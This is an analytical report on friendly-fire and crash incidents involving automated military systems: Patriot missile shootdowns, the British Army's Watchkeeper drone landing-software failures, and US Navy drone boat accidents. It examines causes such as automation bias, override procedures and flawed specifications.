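Robert Riggs, a television reporter who had travelled with a Patriot battery, described crews seeing incoming missiles that did not exist. In *Patriot = H.A.L.?* (2004), he says some of these tracks matched no real object, while others were friendly aircraft misidentified as missiles. If he is right, both failures proposed to explain the F/A-18 shootdown occurred during the war.

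Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had criticised Patriot's record in 1991, offered an explanation in April 2004. He argued that two similar radars working in the same mode could create a "ghost" of a real aircraft. He gives the geometry in *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*.

A radar measures distance by timing an echo. It multiplies the delay by the speed of light, *c*, and halves the result, because the pulse has travelled out and back. Suppose that radar B receives the echo of a pulse that radar A sent, and times it from its own last pulse. If A's pulse left *dt* seconds after B's, and the aircraft is *dR* metres farther from A than from B, then B's computer places a target beyond the real aircraft by

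(*c* × *dt* + *dR*) / 2

For example, if the aircraft is equally far from both radars and A's pulse left 100 microseconds after B's, the ghost appears 15 kilometres too far away. If that gap then shrinks by 10 microseconds every second, the ghost seems to approach at 1,500 metres per second, close to the speed of a Scud, on top of the aircraft's own motion. These numbers are only illustrative, but two working radars could make a slow aircraft look like a fast target in this way.

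Postol suggested that Patriot then matched such ghosts with real aircraft nearby, leading crews to believe they were seeing a missile, according to MIT Technology Review. His theory fits the F/A-18 case fairly well, since Hawley's later account also involves interference between radars. It fits the Tornado case much less well, because that aircraft's real flight path met the criteria for an anti-radiation missile without any ghost. Postol called his analysis an informed guess. In April 2003, he had instead suspected the way Patriot interpreted IFF signals, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*. The same article described broken transponders as an unlikely explanation because there had been three incidents. The RAF board later found that one of the three did involve a broken transponder, so looking for a single cause was probably a mistake.

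### Two of eleven engagements

By Hawley's count, American Patriot units fired on nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and two allied aircraft during the invasion, so fratricides made up 18 percent of the 11 engagements. *Patriot = H.A.L.?* counts three friendly targets in 12 uses, apparently because it includes the F-16, which Patriot never fired at.

The Defense Science Board's task force, which worked from August 2003 to June 2004, called Patriot's missile defence a "substantial success". It judged that eight of the nine interceptions had succeeded and the ninth probably had. It also noted that coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties in the 30 days of the campaign, or more than 4,000 for every Iraqi missile that Patriot engaged. With so many friendly aircraft in the sky, a large share of shots will be mistaken even if the classifier is very accurate. The table assumes that Patriot engages all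 nine missiles, that it fires on every misclassified aircraft, and that each sortie gives one chance of misclassification.

| Friendly sorties misclassified | Mistaken shots in 41,000 sorties | Mistaken shots as a share of all engagements |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 82% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.1 | 31% |
| 1 in 20,500 (the 2003 result) | 2 | 18% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.4 | 4% |
| 1 in 450,000 | 0.1 | 1% |

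The assumption about how many chances Patriot had to make an error favours its critics. The task force thought the batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, which would make the error rate per observation far lower than 1 in 20,500. But crews could have seen without knowing the exact rate that an object shown as a missile on their screen might well be an aircraft, and in 2003 the Army taught them the opposite.

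The task force named three shortfalls. Mode 4 IFF "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and the members were puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Patriot, the Navy's Aegis ships and the Air Force's radar aircraft did not share tracks reliably, so a battery could be "very much alone". Finally, Patriot's displays, software and largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, and the task force wanted operators to have more control. It also acknowledged that it often had too little data to determine the exact causes.

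A spokesman for Raytheon, which builds Patriot, told SpaceNews that the company saw the report as confirmation that the system had performed as designed. This may be true of the Tornado, whose flight met the criteria in the computer. But it would show only that the computer applied its criteria correctly, and the RAF board's complaint was about the criteria themselves.

### Hawley's explanation

Hawley joined the inquiry after Major General Michael Vane, the air-defence commander at Fort Bliss, emailed to ask how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Vane also complained about trust in automation, which Hawley quoted as "absolute trust" in his 2007 report and "unwarranted trust" in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). Hawley's team spent the summer and autumn of 2004 reading the boards' files, interviewing specialists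 and watching crews train.

The team traced the shootdowns to decisions that engineers and commanders had made years earlier. Designers automated whatever they could and left the rest to the crew without checking whether people could do it. Hawley calls this "undisciplined automation". Operational tests showed that the software sometimes misclassified tracks, but the Army neither fully corrected the fault nor told crews about it in training. It assumed, without testing this, that crews would catch the errors.

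Hawley considers brittleness the core of the problem. The computer applied fixed criteria to every track, including ambiguous ones that called for judgement. A person might have wondered why a supposed missile was descending towards a coalition airfield when aircraft were returning, but the crew were less likely to have such doubts in the job that automation had left them.

*The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) describes how that job had changed from operating a weapon to supervising one. It reproduces a ten-level scale of automation by the engineer Thomas Sheridan, on which Patriot's semi-automatic and automatic modes would be adjacent, at levels 5 and 6. Moving up that one level changes the work a great deal. An operator who must approve each shot has to form a view of the target, while one who only has a veto can sit for hours with nothing to do, lose track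 of the situation and then have seconds to recover it, with skills that have faded from disuse.

Training made this worse. The Army's board of inquiry criticised "rote drills" and called Patriot "too lethal to be placed in the hands of crews" with such limited training. According to Hawley, the Army had reduced its crews' training and experience after 1991. An Army briefing quoted by Government Executive said that Patriot officers had spent 12 years concentrating on ballistic missiles, and that some of their skills for keeping track of aircraft had weakened. The RAF board found that crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

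Excessive trust explains the Tornado shootdown better than the F/A-18 shootdown. By 2 April, commanders no longer trusted the automatic mode enough to leave their launchers ready, and the tactical director meant the order only as preparation. The immediate error was misunderstanding what the order would do. Better training might have prevented it, as might a control that kept "ready to fire" separate from "fire". The Army later added such a control, called Weapon Safe, which requires an operator's explicit consent to each engagement.

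The best evidence for Hawley's emphasis on training comes from a 2006 field test of new Patriot software. The Army had written the software partly to correct the faults of 2003, yet mistaken attacks on friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent". Hawley had warned during the preparations that the test crews were not reaching the required standard. But the system also dropped tracks and matched them wrongly, which even an excellent crew would have struggled with, so the test does not isolate training as the cause.

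Hawley says he warned the Army about relying on the automatic mode as early as 1992, in an unpublished paper. One of the Army's investigators later told him that the paper had "predicted everything that happened" to Patriot in the war. The published version dates from 2005 and refers to the shootdowns, so readers cannot use it to check what he predicted beforehand. But there is independent evidence that the Army had warning. Patriot targeted friendly aircraft twice in an exercise in March 2000 and made more simulated attacks on them in April 2002, according to the Arms Control Association's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*. Hawley also criticises specialists in his own profession for assessing Patriot for some 20 years without warning of these problems.

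### Whether the development process was to blame

In *Machine Failing*, Jeffrey Ding cites the 2003 shootdowns among the accidents that support his argument against the waterfall method of developing military software. Hawley gives a similar account of Patriot, calling the development process an "irreversible waterfall" because there is rarely time or money for a redesign after the tests. Ding draws on Hawley's recollections, so the two accounts are not fully independent.

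The waterfall process explains why the first Patriot had an automatic mode that suited another weapon. It explains less well why the mode was still dangerous in 2003. By then Patriot had been in service for 19 years and had gone through several major upgrades. Its operators had reported close calls in 1991, and the problem had recurred in later tests. The Army received this feedback in time for several new versions of the software but did not act on it adequately. More contact between engineers and crews during development would have helped only if somebody had been willing to treat a misclassified aircraft as a serious fault. Hawley recalls that officials tended to dismiss such findings as training issues to fix later, and most of them went unfixed.

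### What had changed by 2017

By 2017 the Army had accepted that Patriot could be wrong. It had added oversight of decisions to fire, and it used incidents like those of 2003 to teach trainees to question the computer's classification.

Hawley thought most of the deeper problems remained. Training was not much longer, and the Army still moved soldiers to other posts before they became proficient. In tests of new software, crews still made the kinds of mistakes that had led to the shootdowns, especially when events did not follow the script. The Pentagon also required "positive human control" of such weapons but did not clearly define it, and in practice it could mean little more than "a warm body" at the console. Hawley argued that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated.

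He did not want to abolish the automatic mode, because a large salvo of ballistic missiles could overwhelm a crew that insisted on approving every shot. The Defense Science Board also recognised that defending against heavy missile attacks requires a largely automatic system. An Army that restricts the mode to protect its own aircraft therefore gives up some protection against missiles.

### A suspected Patriot case in Kuwait, 2026

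On 2 March 2026, friendly fire brought down three American F-15E fighters over Kuwait during an Iranian missile and drone attack. All six crew members survived. US Central Command blamed Kuwaiti air defences, according to *Μαχητικό αεροσκάφος του Κουβέιτ κατέρριψε κατά λάθος τα τρία F-15 των ΗΠΑ* on the Greek news site Newsbomb. Observers at first suspected Kuwait's Patriot batteries.

The Wall Street Journal then reported, citing people familiar with the early findings, that the pilot of a Kuwaiti F/A-18 had fired three missiles at the jets after misidentifying them. Reuters could not verify the report, but the damage gives it some support. The Bosnian newspaper Avaz reported in *Tri američka aviona Boeing F-15E Strike Eagle oborio je kuvajtski borbeni avion* that Tyler Rogoway, an editor at TWZ, argued that the damage to an F-15E in one video did not look like damage from a heavy Patriot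 missile, and that the survival of all six crew members pointed to smaller warheads. If the Journal's sources were right, a pilot made the mistake that observers had first blamed on Patriot.

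## The British Army's Watchkeeper drone crashes, 2014 to 2018

Five of the British Army's Watchkeeper surveillance drones crashed between 2014 and 2018. In three of the crashes, the flight computer was wrong about whether the aircraft was on the ground. Two aircraft dived into a runway because the computer had registered a landing too early, and a third took off again because the computer had missed a real landing. The other two fell into the sea off Wales.

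The best documented of the five crashes is that of WK006 at Boscombe Down, a military airfield in Wiltshire, on 2 November 2015. The Defence Safety Authority's *Service Inquiry Watchkeeper 006* (2016) gives the landing software's conditions, their numerical thresholds and when the aircraft met them. The altimeters and the flight computer were all working. The crash is one of the cases in which software followed its written rules in a situation they did not suit.

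### How Watchkeeper lands

Watchkeeper has a wingspan of 11 metres and weighs up to half a tonne. Its crew sit in a container on the ground. The pilot commands a phase of flight, such as landing, and the flight computer controls the throttle, the flaps and the V-shaped tail. The crew can abort a landing or cut the engine, but they cannot fly the aircraft by hand.

The landing begins at the "connect point", the last waypoint on the route home. There the computer lowers the flaps, switches on two laser altimeters and starts a descent at an angle of three degrees. A ground radar normally guides the aircraft, with GPS as the backup. At the "under-run point", between 500 and 2,000 metres from touchdown, the computer compares the altimeter readings with each other and with the GPS height. Seven metres above the runway, it halves the angle of descent and lines the aircraft up. After touchdown, it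 pushes the nose down so that the front wheel can steer, idles the engine and lets the aircraft roll into a cable.

Elbit Systems and Thales developed Watchkeeper from the Hermes 450, an Israeli drone that detected touchdown with a mechanical switch on its main landing gear. Thales, the main contractor, told the panel that some of these switches had failed and that rough airstrips would damage them more often, so it removed the switch and had the software infer touchdown from the aircraft's motion. Watchkeeper still had a switch on its nose gear to keep the powerful laser and the radar from operating on the ground, but the flight computer did not use it to detect a landing.

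### The conditions for a touchdown

In simplified form, the software applied these rules:

1. After the connect point, if the laser altimeters give valid heights below 1 metre for a tenth of a second, open a "ground touch window".
2. While the window is open, if *a* − *q* exceeds 7 for a tenth of a second, register a first touch.
3. If the load on the aircraft then falls below normal, register a bounce. When the load rises again, set the aircraft's state to "on ground".
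4. If the aircraft is not rolling along the runway 2.8 seconds after the first low altimeter readings, abort the landing and reset the state to "in air".
5. Seven metres above the runway, begin the final manoeuvre. As soon as the state is "on ground", push the nose down.

Here *a* is the change in vertical acceleration from level flight, in metres per second squared. It is positive when something pushes the aircraft up. The variable *q* is the rate at which the nose is rising or falling, in degrees per second, and it is negative when the nose is falling.

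In a real landing, the runway pushes the main wheels up and the nose then drops. With invented figures of 3 for *a* and −5 for *q*, the result is 3 − (−5) = 8, which registers as a touch. But an aircraft that tips sharply into a descent can also pass this test. If *a* is −4 and *q* is −12, the result is again 8, without any contact. The test was safe only if the window opened just before landing, which depended on the altimeters.

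### Three approaches in fog

The crew launched the drone at 11:06 in visibility of 150 metres, to practise with a radar that works through cloud. The pilot and the payload operator had not flown since finishing their training. The weather was forecast to improve but did not. By the time the drone returned, the cloud base was below 100 feet and the ground radar for landing was not working, so the drone had to land by GPS.

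At the connect point, about 110 metres up, the lasers reflected off cloud just beneath the aircraft. The altimeters gave heights of less than a metre on all three approaches.

| | First approach | Second approach | Third approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect point | 15:38:04 | 15:42:54 | 15:49:46 |
| Altimeter readings (metres) | 0.53 and 0.85 | 0.25 and 0.78 | 0.34 and 0.94 |
| False touch | None | After 1.3 seconds | After 1.2 seconds |
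| Time limit reached | 2.8 seconds after the readings | 2.8 seconds after the readings | 2.8 seconds after the readings |
| Result | Automatic abort | Automatic abort | Crew's override cancelled the abort |

After the first abort, the crew saw the caution "LAND STATUS TIMEOUT". They sent the landing command again in case the aircraft had not received it, which suggests that they did not know what had timed out. The aircraft turned back towards the start of the landing route, and the crew aborted manually. On the second approach they saw the same caution, and their display briefly showed "Air Jump", the software's term for a bounce. They discussed this with the officer who had authorised the flight, a civilian contractor with 435 hours on Watchkeeper. At 15:45:40 they selected "master override", which cancels every automatic abort.

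On the third approach, the aircraft reached the connect point above its planned descent path, so the computer tipped the nose down at up to 12 degrees per second. This manoeuvre satisfied the test for a touch. It also reduced the load on the aircraft, which the computer registered as a bounce. When the load rose again, the computer set the state to "on ground", although the aircraft was 325 feet up. The aircraft was not rolling along a runway when the time limit expired, which would have triggered an abort, but the override cancelled it.

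For the next 57 seconds the aircraft flew an ordinary approach in the "on ground" state. At the under-run point it was 136 feet (41 metres) up, but the altimeters read 0.58 and 1.61 metres. The computer compared these readings with the GPS height and rejected both, but the aircraft stayed in the "on ground" state that earlier altimeter readings had helped to produce. At 23 feet (seven metres) the computer began the final manoeuvre and almost immediately moved the tail to press the front wheel onto the runway. The aircraft hit the ground about a second and a half later, pitched 35 degrees nose down, and slid for 120 metres. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was beyond economical repair.

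The crew could do nothing in that last second and a half, but in the 57 seconds before, they could have pressed the abort button, which still worked under master override and would have reset the state to "in air". However, the only caution about the landing sequence was one they had already seen twice, and they had selected the override to stop that caution from ending the approach.

The panel used "causal factor" only for a condition that led directly to the accident. It named three: the cloud at the connect point, the use of the laser altimeters there, and flawed software logic. It called the nose-down manoeuvre and the decision to fly in that forecast "contributory", meaning that they made the accident more likely.

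### Why the crew overrode the checks

By the time the crew selected master override, they had already switched off another protection. Before the first approach, they had selected the "altitude deviation" override, following their reference cards for low cloud. This stopped the computer from aborting when the altimeters showed the ground too close. The override's name did not match its function because of a known fault that swapped the functions of two overrides. With neither master override nor this one selected, the aircraft would have aborted all three approaches.

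According to the Defence Safety Authority, the main purpose of the altitude override was to suppress false alarms from cloud beneath the connect point. Whoever wrote the low-cloud procedure therefore knew that cloud could produce false heights there. The procedure suppressed the alarm, but the false heights still went to the part of the software that detected touchdown. This is probably the most serious finding in the case, because part of the hazard was known before the aircraft took off.

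The panel thought the crew had come to regard landing in cloud as safe and normal because this procedure existed. The captain also reported feeling pressure to land. The crew had a half-hour slot, and it would be dark within 90 minutes. But no other aircraft was due at the airfield, Watchkeeper had fuel for hours, and air traffic controllers would most likely have extended the slot. The ground station recording contains no discussion of waiting for a gap in the cloud.

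Master override made a greater difference than altitude override, as the second approach shows. The altimeter readings were similar and the computer registered the same false touch and bounce, but only altitude override was on. When the time limit expired, the aircraft aborted the landing and climbed away undamaged. The second approach is therefore close to a test of what would have happened without master override. A Thales presentation in March 2015 had recommended master override for landings where going round again might put people at greater risk, and it is not obvious that another circuit would have done so here.

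### Whether the software met its specification

NASA's case study *Storm Clouds Over Stonehenge* concludes that the software worked as designed but not as intended. The recordings support the claim that it worked as designed. On each approach, the computer recorded the timeout exactly 2.8 seconds after the low altimeter readings, which is the interval the specification implies. The panel also checked the recordings of the touch, the bounce and the "on ground" state against the written thresholds, and they matched.

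One note in the specification makes it unclear whether the software followed it. The note, at the end of the extract on opening the window, says the aircraft's altitude "shall be the WGS84 altitude", meaning the height from GPS. Elbit, which owned the specification, confirmed that the software took this height from the laser altimeters. If the note applies only when master override is on and the altimeters have failed, the software followed the specification. If it applies to every landing, the software departed from the specification, and a computer that followed the note would not have opened the window at 362 feet. The panel treated the conditions as met and did not discuss the note. Its reading is plausible, but the specification should have made clear when the note applies, because the whole diagnosis depends on that document.

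The designers had enough information to see that the rule was unsafe. The altimeters' manufacturer gave their effective range as 1 to 50 metres, with a maximum of 80 metres over a white surface. At 110 metres they could not have measured the ground, so any low reading there had to be false. The aircraft also had a usable height from its other sensors, and the panel found that its recorded altitude was accurate to well within a metre just before the crash. If the software had compared the two heights at the connect point, as it did later at the under-run point, the window would not have opened.

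Certification missed this problem, although the flight computer's software was certified to the second-highest of four safety levels. Stricter certification requirements than expected had helped delay the programme, which was due to enter service in 2010. Certification mostly checks code against its specification, so it can miss a faulty requirement, as the reviews of the first Ariane 5 did.

The Watchkeeper panel called the software's logic flawed, whereas the US Navy's report on the John McCain excused software for meeting its requirements. The panel recommended that the software never command post-landing actions in the air. The head of the Defence Safety Authority went further, judging that Watchkeeper should no longer be considered an "all-weather" aircraft, according to Shephard Media's *Watchkeeper all-weather capability ‘not true’*.

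### The earlier false landing, in 2014

WK031 had crashed in much the same way on 16 October 2014, at West Wales Airport near Aberporth. FlightGlobal's *Crashed Watchkeeper thought it had landed* reported that the aircraft pitched nose down while still 10 to 15 feet above the runway, because the system had determined that it had landed. The crew had used an override to get the aircraft down as bad weather approached. They received no alert and believed everything was in order for landing, according to IBTimes UK's *Oops! Multi-million pound UK Army surveillance drone crashed due to computer glitch*.

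In this case the window opened at the wrong height for a different reason. If master override is on and the altimeters disagree after the under-run point, the computer ignores both and opens the window at 20 metres, to allow for errors in the GPS height. At WK006's rate of descent, an aircraft takes about eight seconds to go from 20 metres to 7. During that time the software can detect whether the wheels have touched anything only from the aircraft's motion. The WK006 panel noted that a false touch inside this taller window had led to the loss of WK031.

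In both crashes, the aircraft passed a touchdown test while still in flight, which led the computer to command the nose down. WK006's computer should have rejected its altimeters at the connect point but did not, whereas WK031's computer could not use its altimeters and fell back on a taller window. A height check would easily have prevented the 2015 crash. It would have been less reliable in 2014, because an error in the GPS height could be almost as large as the height itself. A working switch on the main wheels would have prevented both crashes, which weakens the case for removing it, although Thales was right that a broken switch causes other problems.

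### Two aircraft lost at sea

WK042 fell into Cardigan Bay on 3 February 2017, according to the Defence Safety Authority's *Loss of Watchkeeper (WK042) Unmanned Air Vehicle over Cardigan Bay* (2019). It was testing a new ice-detection system in bad weather. Cambrian News' *Military inquiry after drone crashed into sea* reported that investigators blamed moisture in one of its pitot sensors, which measure airspeed from the pressure of the oncoming air. They concluded that the moisture had made the automatic flight system malfunction until the aircraft stalled. Watchkeeper has two pitot probes, but only one of them measures the angle at which the air meets the aircraft, which determines when a wing stalls. The crew could follow the flight only through the data the aircraft sent them, so a false but believable airspeed would probably have looked normal on their screens.

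WK043 crashed in the same bay on 24 March 2017. According to the Morning Star's *IT glitch caused fourth army drone crash near Welsh village, report finds*, it had taken off in fair weather and was 20 minutes into a training flight, with Thales instructing the Royal Artillery pilots. The inquiry attributed the crash to computer failure and found that inadequate training had contributed. Janes describes the likely cause as a flight-control system failure that left a backup component not working. Watchkeeper's flight computer has two halves, and a monitor compares their condition and selects which one controls the aircraft. This protects the aircraft only while the spare half works. The finding about training implies that the crew had some warning they could have acted on, since better training would not have helped otherwise.

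### The landing that the computer missed

WK050 crashed near Aberporth on 13 June 2018. Janes dates the accident to June 2017, but the Ministry of Defence (2019) released its report in reply to a June 2019 request about a crash "last June". The aircraft touched down beyond its planned point and veered to the right. The computer did not register the touchdown, so near the end of the runway it aborted the landing and increased engine power, and the aircraft climbed away. The pilot cut the engine at 40 feet, and the aircraft hit a tree less than a mile from a school holding its sports day. The report concluded that "the pressing of the engine cut was the cause of the accident", according to UAS Vision's *Report Reveals Watchkeeper Crashed into Tree near Aberporth*.

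That conclusion is accurate but too narrow. The automatic abort would otherwise have taken the aircraft round for another approach, so the pilot's action did turn a missed landing into a crash. But the pilot would not have faced the decision if the computer had registered the touchdown. What the pilot could see also matters a great deal, because cutting the engine is sensible if an aircraft seems to be running off the end of a runway but disastrous if it is climbing. The WK006 panel named the software logic as a causal factor, as well as the conditions that exposed it. By that standard, the computer's failure to register the touchdown should also have been listed as a causal factor.

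The crash also shows a difficulty in correcting the earlier fault. A stricter touchdown test will register fewer false landings in the air, but it is more likely to miss a gentle real one. It is unclear from the published accounts whether engineers had made the test stricter by 2018, or whether such a change affected WK050.

### What the records could show

The WK006 panel had unusually good evidence. The flight computer survived the crash with its recordings, which captured changes of state as little as a twentieth of a second apart. Ground computer logs showed when the crew selected each override, and ground station audio recorded what they said about it. Surveyors measured the marks on the runway, and the first matched the aircraft's recorded position at impact. The manufacturers of the altimeters and navigation units tested their own equipment.

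The investigation's main weakness was that the panel depended on the companies whose work it was judging. Elbit made the first analysis of the data, and the panel could read the full specification only under the supervision of Thales and its joint venture with Elbit. The panel sensibly treated Elbit's analysis as a starting point, compared the recordings with the specification itself, and published the important extracts. Readers can therefore repeat much of the check by hand, which they cannot do for the USS Gettysburg or Patriot shootdowns.

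The investigators of WK042 had much less evidence. An underwater search found no wreckage, and only fragments later washed ashore. Without the flight computer, they could use only the data that the aircraft had transmitted before it crashed. They could not examine the pitot sensor either, so they inferred the moisture from the aircraft's behaviour and the weather. That inference is reasonable but less secure than the explanation for WK006. The Army did recover a Watchkeeper that later came down in the Mediterranean, according to Forces News' *Investigation under way over Watchkeeper crash in Mediterranean*.

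Simulating WK042's flight with a false airspeed could fill some of these gaps. Lieutenant General Richard Felton, a former head of the Defence Safety Authority, criticised both Thales and the Ministry of Defence for not making full use of simulation or their data, Janes reported. The criticism also applies to WK006. Running the landing software with altimeter readings of half a metre at the connect point, and a steep enough tip into the descent, would have revealed the false touchdown without losing an aircraft. The low-cloud procedure shows that somebody already knew such readings occurred.

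### Why the crashes continued

The inquiries were slow, and twice another Watchkeeper crashed before the findings were published. The Ministry of Defence's *Service Inquiry into the Watchkeeper (WK031) Unmanned Air Vehicle (UAV) accident* (2016) came out on 12 August 2016, nine months after WK006 had crashed. The WK042 panel submitted its report in April 2018, but the Ministry did not publish the findings on the two 2017 crashes until April 2019, ten months after WK050 hit the tree. The Ministry had not disclosed the 2017 crashes when they happened. According to The Register's *Two drones, two crashes in two months* (2017), they became public through an admiral's chance remark in September 2017, when the fleet had already been grounded for four months.

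Delay cannot be the whole explanation, because the people responsible for Watchkeeper did not have to wait for the published reports. The companies wrote technical notes on WK031 within three weeks of its crash. The Military Aviation Authority, which regulates British military flying, issued safety advice in February 2015, and the Army resumed flying in March. In June, Thales wrote a note on possible modifications. Yet in November the same touchdown logic was still in service, and crews could still select master override. A temporary ban on the override would have caused little disruption and saved WK006.

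Completely fixing the landing software would not have saved the two aircraft that fell into the sea, because their faults were in other parts of the system. Felton saw a more general problem, writing that the Ministry and Thales had "an incomplete level of detailed technical understanding of the Watchkeeper system" and that its operators had to cope with too much complexity. His criticism fits the WK006 crew, who repeated a command because they did not understand a caution, but it is too broad to predict which part would fail next. The inquiries into the 2017 crashes recommended more than 50 modifications to the system, along with changes to operations and flight procedures.

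The five wrecked aircraft were almost a tenth of the 54 the Army had bought, as Forces News' *Military Drone Crashed Into A Tree In Wales, MOD Report Reveals* noted. In November 2024 the defence secretary, John Healey, told Parliament that the Army would retire Watchkeeper because technology had overtaken it.

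## US Navy drone boats, 2024 to 2025

The panel that examined the Watchkeeper crash at Boscombe Down had the flight computer's recordings and published the rules the computer followed. Outsiders have much less information about three accidents involving the kind of small drone boat that the US Navy has been testing. In August 2024 an autonomous boat cut a rowing scull in half in Baltimore. In June 2025 another drone boat capsized the boat towing it out of a Californian harbour, and a few weeks later one drone boat ran into another off the Californian coast.

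Nobody was seriously hurt. The Coast Guard closed its investigation of the Baltimore collision in March 2026 and published a report. The public evidence on the two California accidents consists of a short Navy statement, some video, anonymous sources and a journalist's book.

### The boat and its layers of control

The Navy's main small drone boat is the Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft, or GARC, which BlackSea Technologies builds in Baltimore. It is 16 feet long, carries up to 1,000 pounds and has a range of 700 nautical miles at 22 knots, according to Military Times' *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise* (2026). Operators can drive it manually or have it follow a target by radar, and can control one boat or a swarm.

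The hull's own electronics run the boat's engine and steering, and people working close to it have a handheld safety remote. Above these, autonomy software, which may come from a different company than the hull, decides where the boat goes. In November 2024 the defence contractor L3Harris (2024) announced that the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon technology office, had chosen it to build a control system for hundreds or thousands of uncrewed aircraft, ground vehicles and boats. The work was part of Replicator, a programme to buy thousands of drones.

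This arrangement lets the Navy change the software without changing the boat. But the hull's electronics and the software must then have the same record of the boat's state, including whether autonomy is currently allowed. If the electronics have the boat locked and the software has it released, the boat may do something nobody wanted even if both work as specified. The first Ariane 5 was lost partly because of a similar mismatch, when its flight computer interpreted a diagnostic message as flight data.

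### The rowing scull in Baltimore

On 7 August 2024, a 16-foot autonomous boat, the same length as a GARC, hit and destroyed a 27-foot scull on the Patapsco River during a 72-hour endurance test. The rower, who was from a local rowing club, jumped into the river moments before the collision. Rowers sit with their backs to the direction of travel, so they depend heavily on other boats to keep clear. Two people were observing the drone boat from a crewed boat just north of the collision.

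The testers had turned off the drone boat's collision avoidance system because the observing boat was inside the area where it detected obstacles. With the system on, the drone boat would presumably have kept reacting to its escort. With it off, the two observers were the only lookout, and they had become distracted.

Professional Mariner's *Autonomous vessel was in test mode when it struck rowing scull* reports that the Coast Guard identified five key factors. It also reports that the test required the anti-collision system to be disabled and that the escort boat had a reduced crew. The test plan deserves more emphasis than the observers' lapse, because somebody's attention was almost certain to wander over 72 hours, as it does among Patriot crews who wait all day for one minute of action. The testers had put the escort there for safety, but they switched off the anti-collision system because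 the escort was so close. They could have kept the escort farther away or had the software ignore that one boat. If neither was practical, they needed a lookout with no other job.

It is less certain that the collision avoidance would have saved the scull. The boat's maker claimed that the boat followed the collision regulations, the rules for which vessel must give way, but this claim has not been validated. A scull is also hard for any sensor to detect because it is narrow and sits very low in the water.

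The boat's own records might have helped test the maker's claim. If its sensors kept recording while collision avoidance was off, engineers could easily have run the software on those recordings with the function on and seen whether it would have turned the boat away. The published report describes no examination of software logs. The investigators did not need logs to explain why the boat held its course, since the avoidance function was disabled. But without them, nobody can say whether a boat with working collision avoidance would miss a rower.

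### No standard to test against

The claim was unvalidated partly because the United States had no standard for such boats. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates civilian transport accidents, reached that conclusion after a collision on Lake Erie that happened three days after the one in Baltimore. According to Boating Industry's *NTSB Calls for Stronger Safety Standards for Uncrewed Surface Vessels* (2026), the board found no industry-wide standards for the visibility, collision avoidance or safe navigation of such vessels in American inland and territorial waters. On 27 October 2026 it recommended that the Coast Guard write such standards and make them regulations.

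The Lake Erie boat was a research craft belonging to the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), not the Navy. It was about 16 feet long, with only a foot of its hull above the water. It was in a mode that returned it to preset points if it drifted more than 150 feet when a motorboat ran into it at about 20 knots. The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Calls for Better Regulation of USV Navigational Safety* reports that the remote pilot was working from home, with the craft's navigation cameras and video recording turned off. NOAA therefore had no lookout and no footage of the collision.

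The NTSB asked NOAA to match its monitoring to how autonomous the craft is in a given mode and place. By that standard, the Baltimore test also had too few people monitoring the boat. A boat that cannot avoid others by itself needs at least as much watching as a crewed boat, even if it is marketed as autonomous.

After its Baltimore investigation, the Coast Guard issued Findings of Concern, a type of notice that publicises unsafe conditions and encourages voluntary action. MarineLink's *Coast Guard Issues Notice on Unmanned Vessels* (2026) reports that several operators had been running uncrewed craft in and near the approaches to major West Coast ports without first contacting the local Coast Guard commander. The Coast Guard "strongly recommends" that operators make contact first, but this is also voluntary.

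### Three minutes at Channel Islands Harbor

On the afternoon of 23 June 2025, support boats were towing several drone boats out of Channel Islands Harbor, near a naval base north-west of Los Angeles. Replicator's deadline for delivering thousands of drones was less than two months away. *Project Maven* (2026), by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, gives the most detailed account of what followed. The blog post *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled until the boats were* (Isegoria, 2026) quotes the passage at length.

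The boats were GARCs, some running software from L3Harris and others running software from its rival, Anduril. The day's tests were meant to check the software more than the hulls. As a precaution, the engines were in neutral and autonomy was to stay off until the boats were well out to sea.

One of the L3Harris boats suddenly sped away with the towline still attached. It repeatedly sped up and slowed down, then swung from one side of the towboat to the other in rough semicircles. The towboat's captain had no way to control it, and his boat capsized, throwing him into the water. The drone boat then turned and sped back towards the towboat. A second captain drove his vessel between them, and a third pulled the first captain out of the water. According to Manson, the episode lasted three minutes.

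### What set the boat moving

About a week later, the Navy told DefenseScoop that a preliminary investigation indicated the boat had received an "inadvertent command" that turned its engine on (*Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*). A spokesperson would not say whether a person or a technical fault had sent the command, or confirm that the boat was a GARC.

In August, Reuters published a longer investigation, which Dawn carried as *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025). One person with direct knowledge blamed both this accident and the July collision on software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and the external autonomy software.

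Manson gives the most specific explanation. She writes that a safety investigation traced the accident to an operator on the dock, who had mistakenly sent a message that released the safety lock meant to keep the boat from entering autonomous mode.

| Account | What went wrong | Who or what was responsible | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navy, in DefenseScoop | An inadvertent command turned the engine on | Not stated | Preliminary investigation |
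| Reuters, in Dawn | Software failures, human error and poor communication between systems | People and software | One anonymous person, speaking of two accidents together |
| Manson | A message from the dock released the lock on autonomous mode | An operator's slip | A safety investigation |

The accounts are compatible, since the operator's message could be both the inadvertent command in the Navy's account and the human error that Reuters' source had in mind. They differ in how much they attribute to the software. The Reuters source is hard to use on this point because the communication failures may relate mainly to the July collision.

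Manson's account is also incomplete, because releasing a lock that prevents autonomous mode is not the same as switching that mode on, and she writes only that the mode had "somehow turned on". Perhaps the software had already sent a request for control, which took effect when the lock was released, or perhaps one message both released the lock and switched the mode on. If a request was already pending, the accident closely resembles the F/A-18 shootdown of 2003, when a Patriot officer ordered launchers to "ready" without realising that the automatic mode would then fire. In each case, someone removed the only safeguard stopping the system from acting, without expecting it to act.

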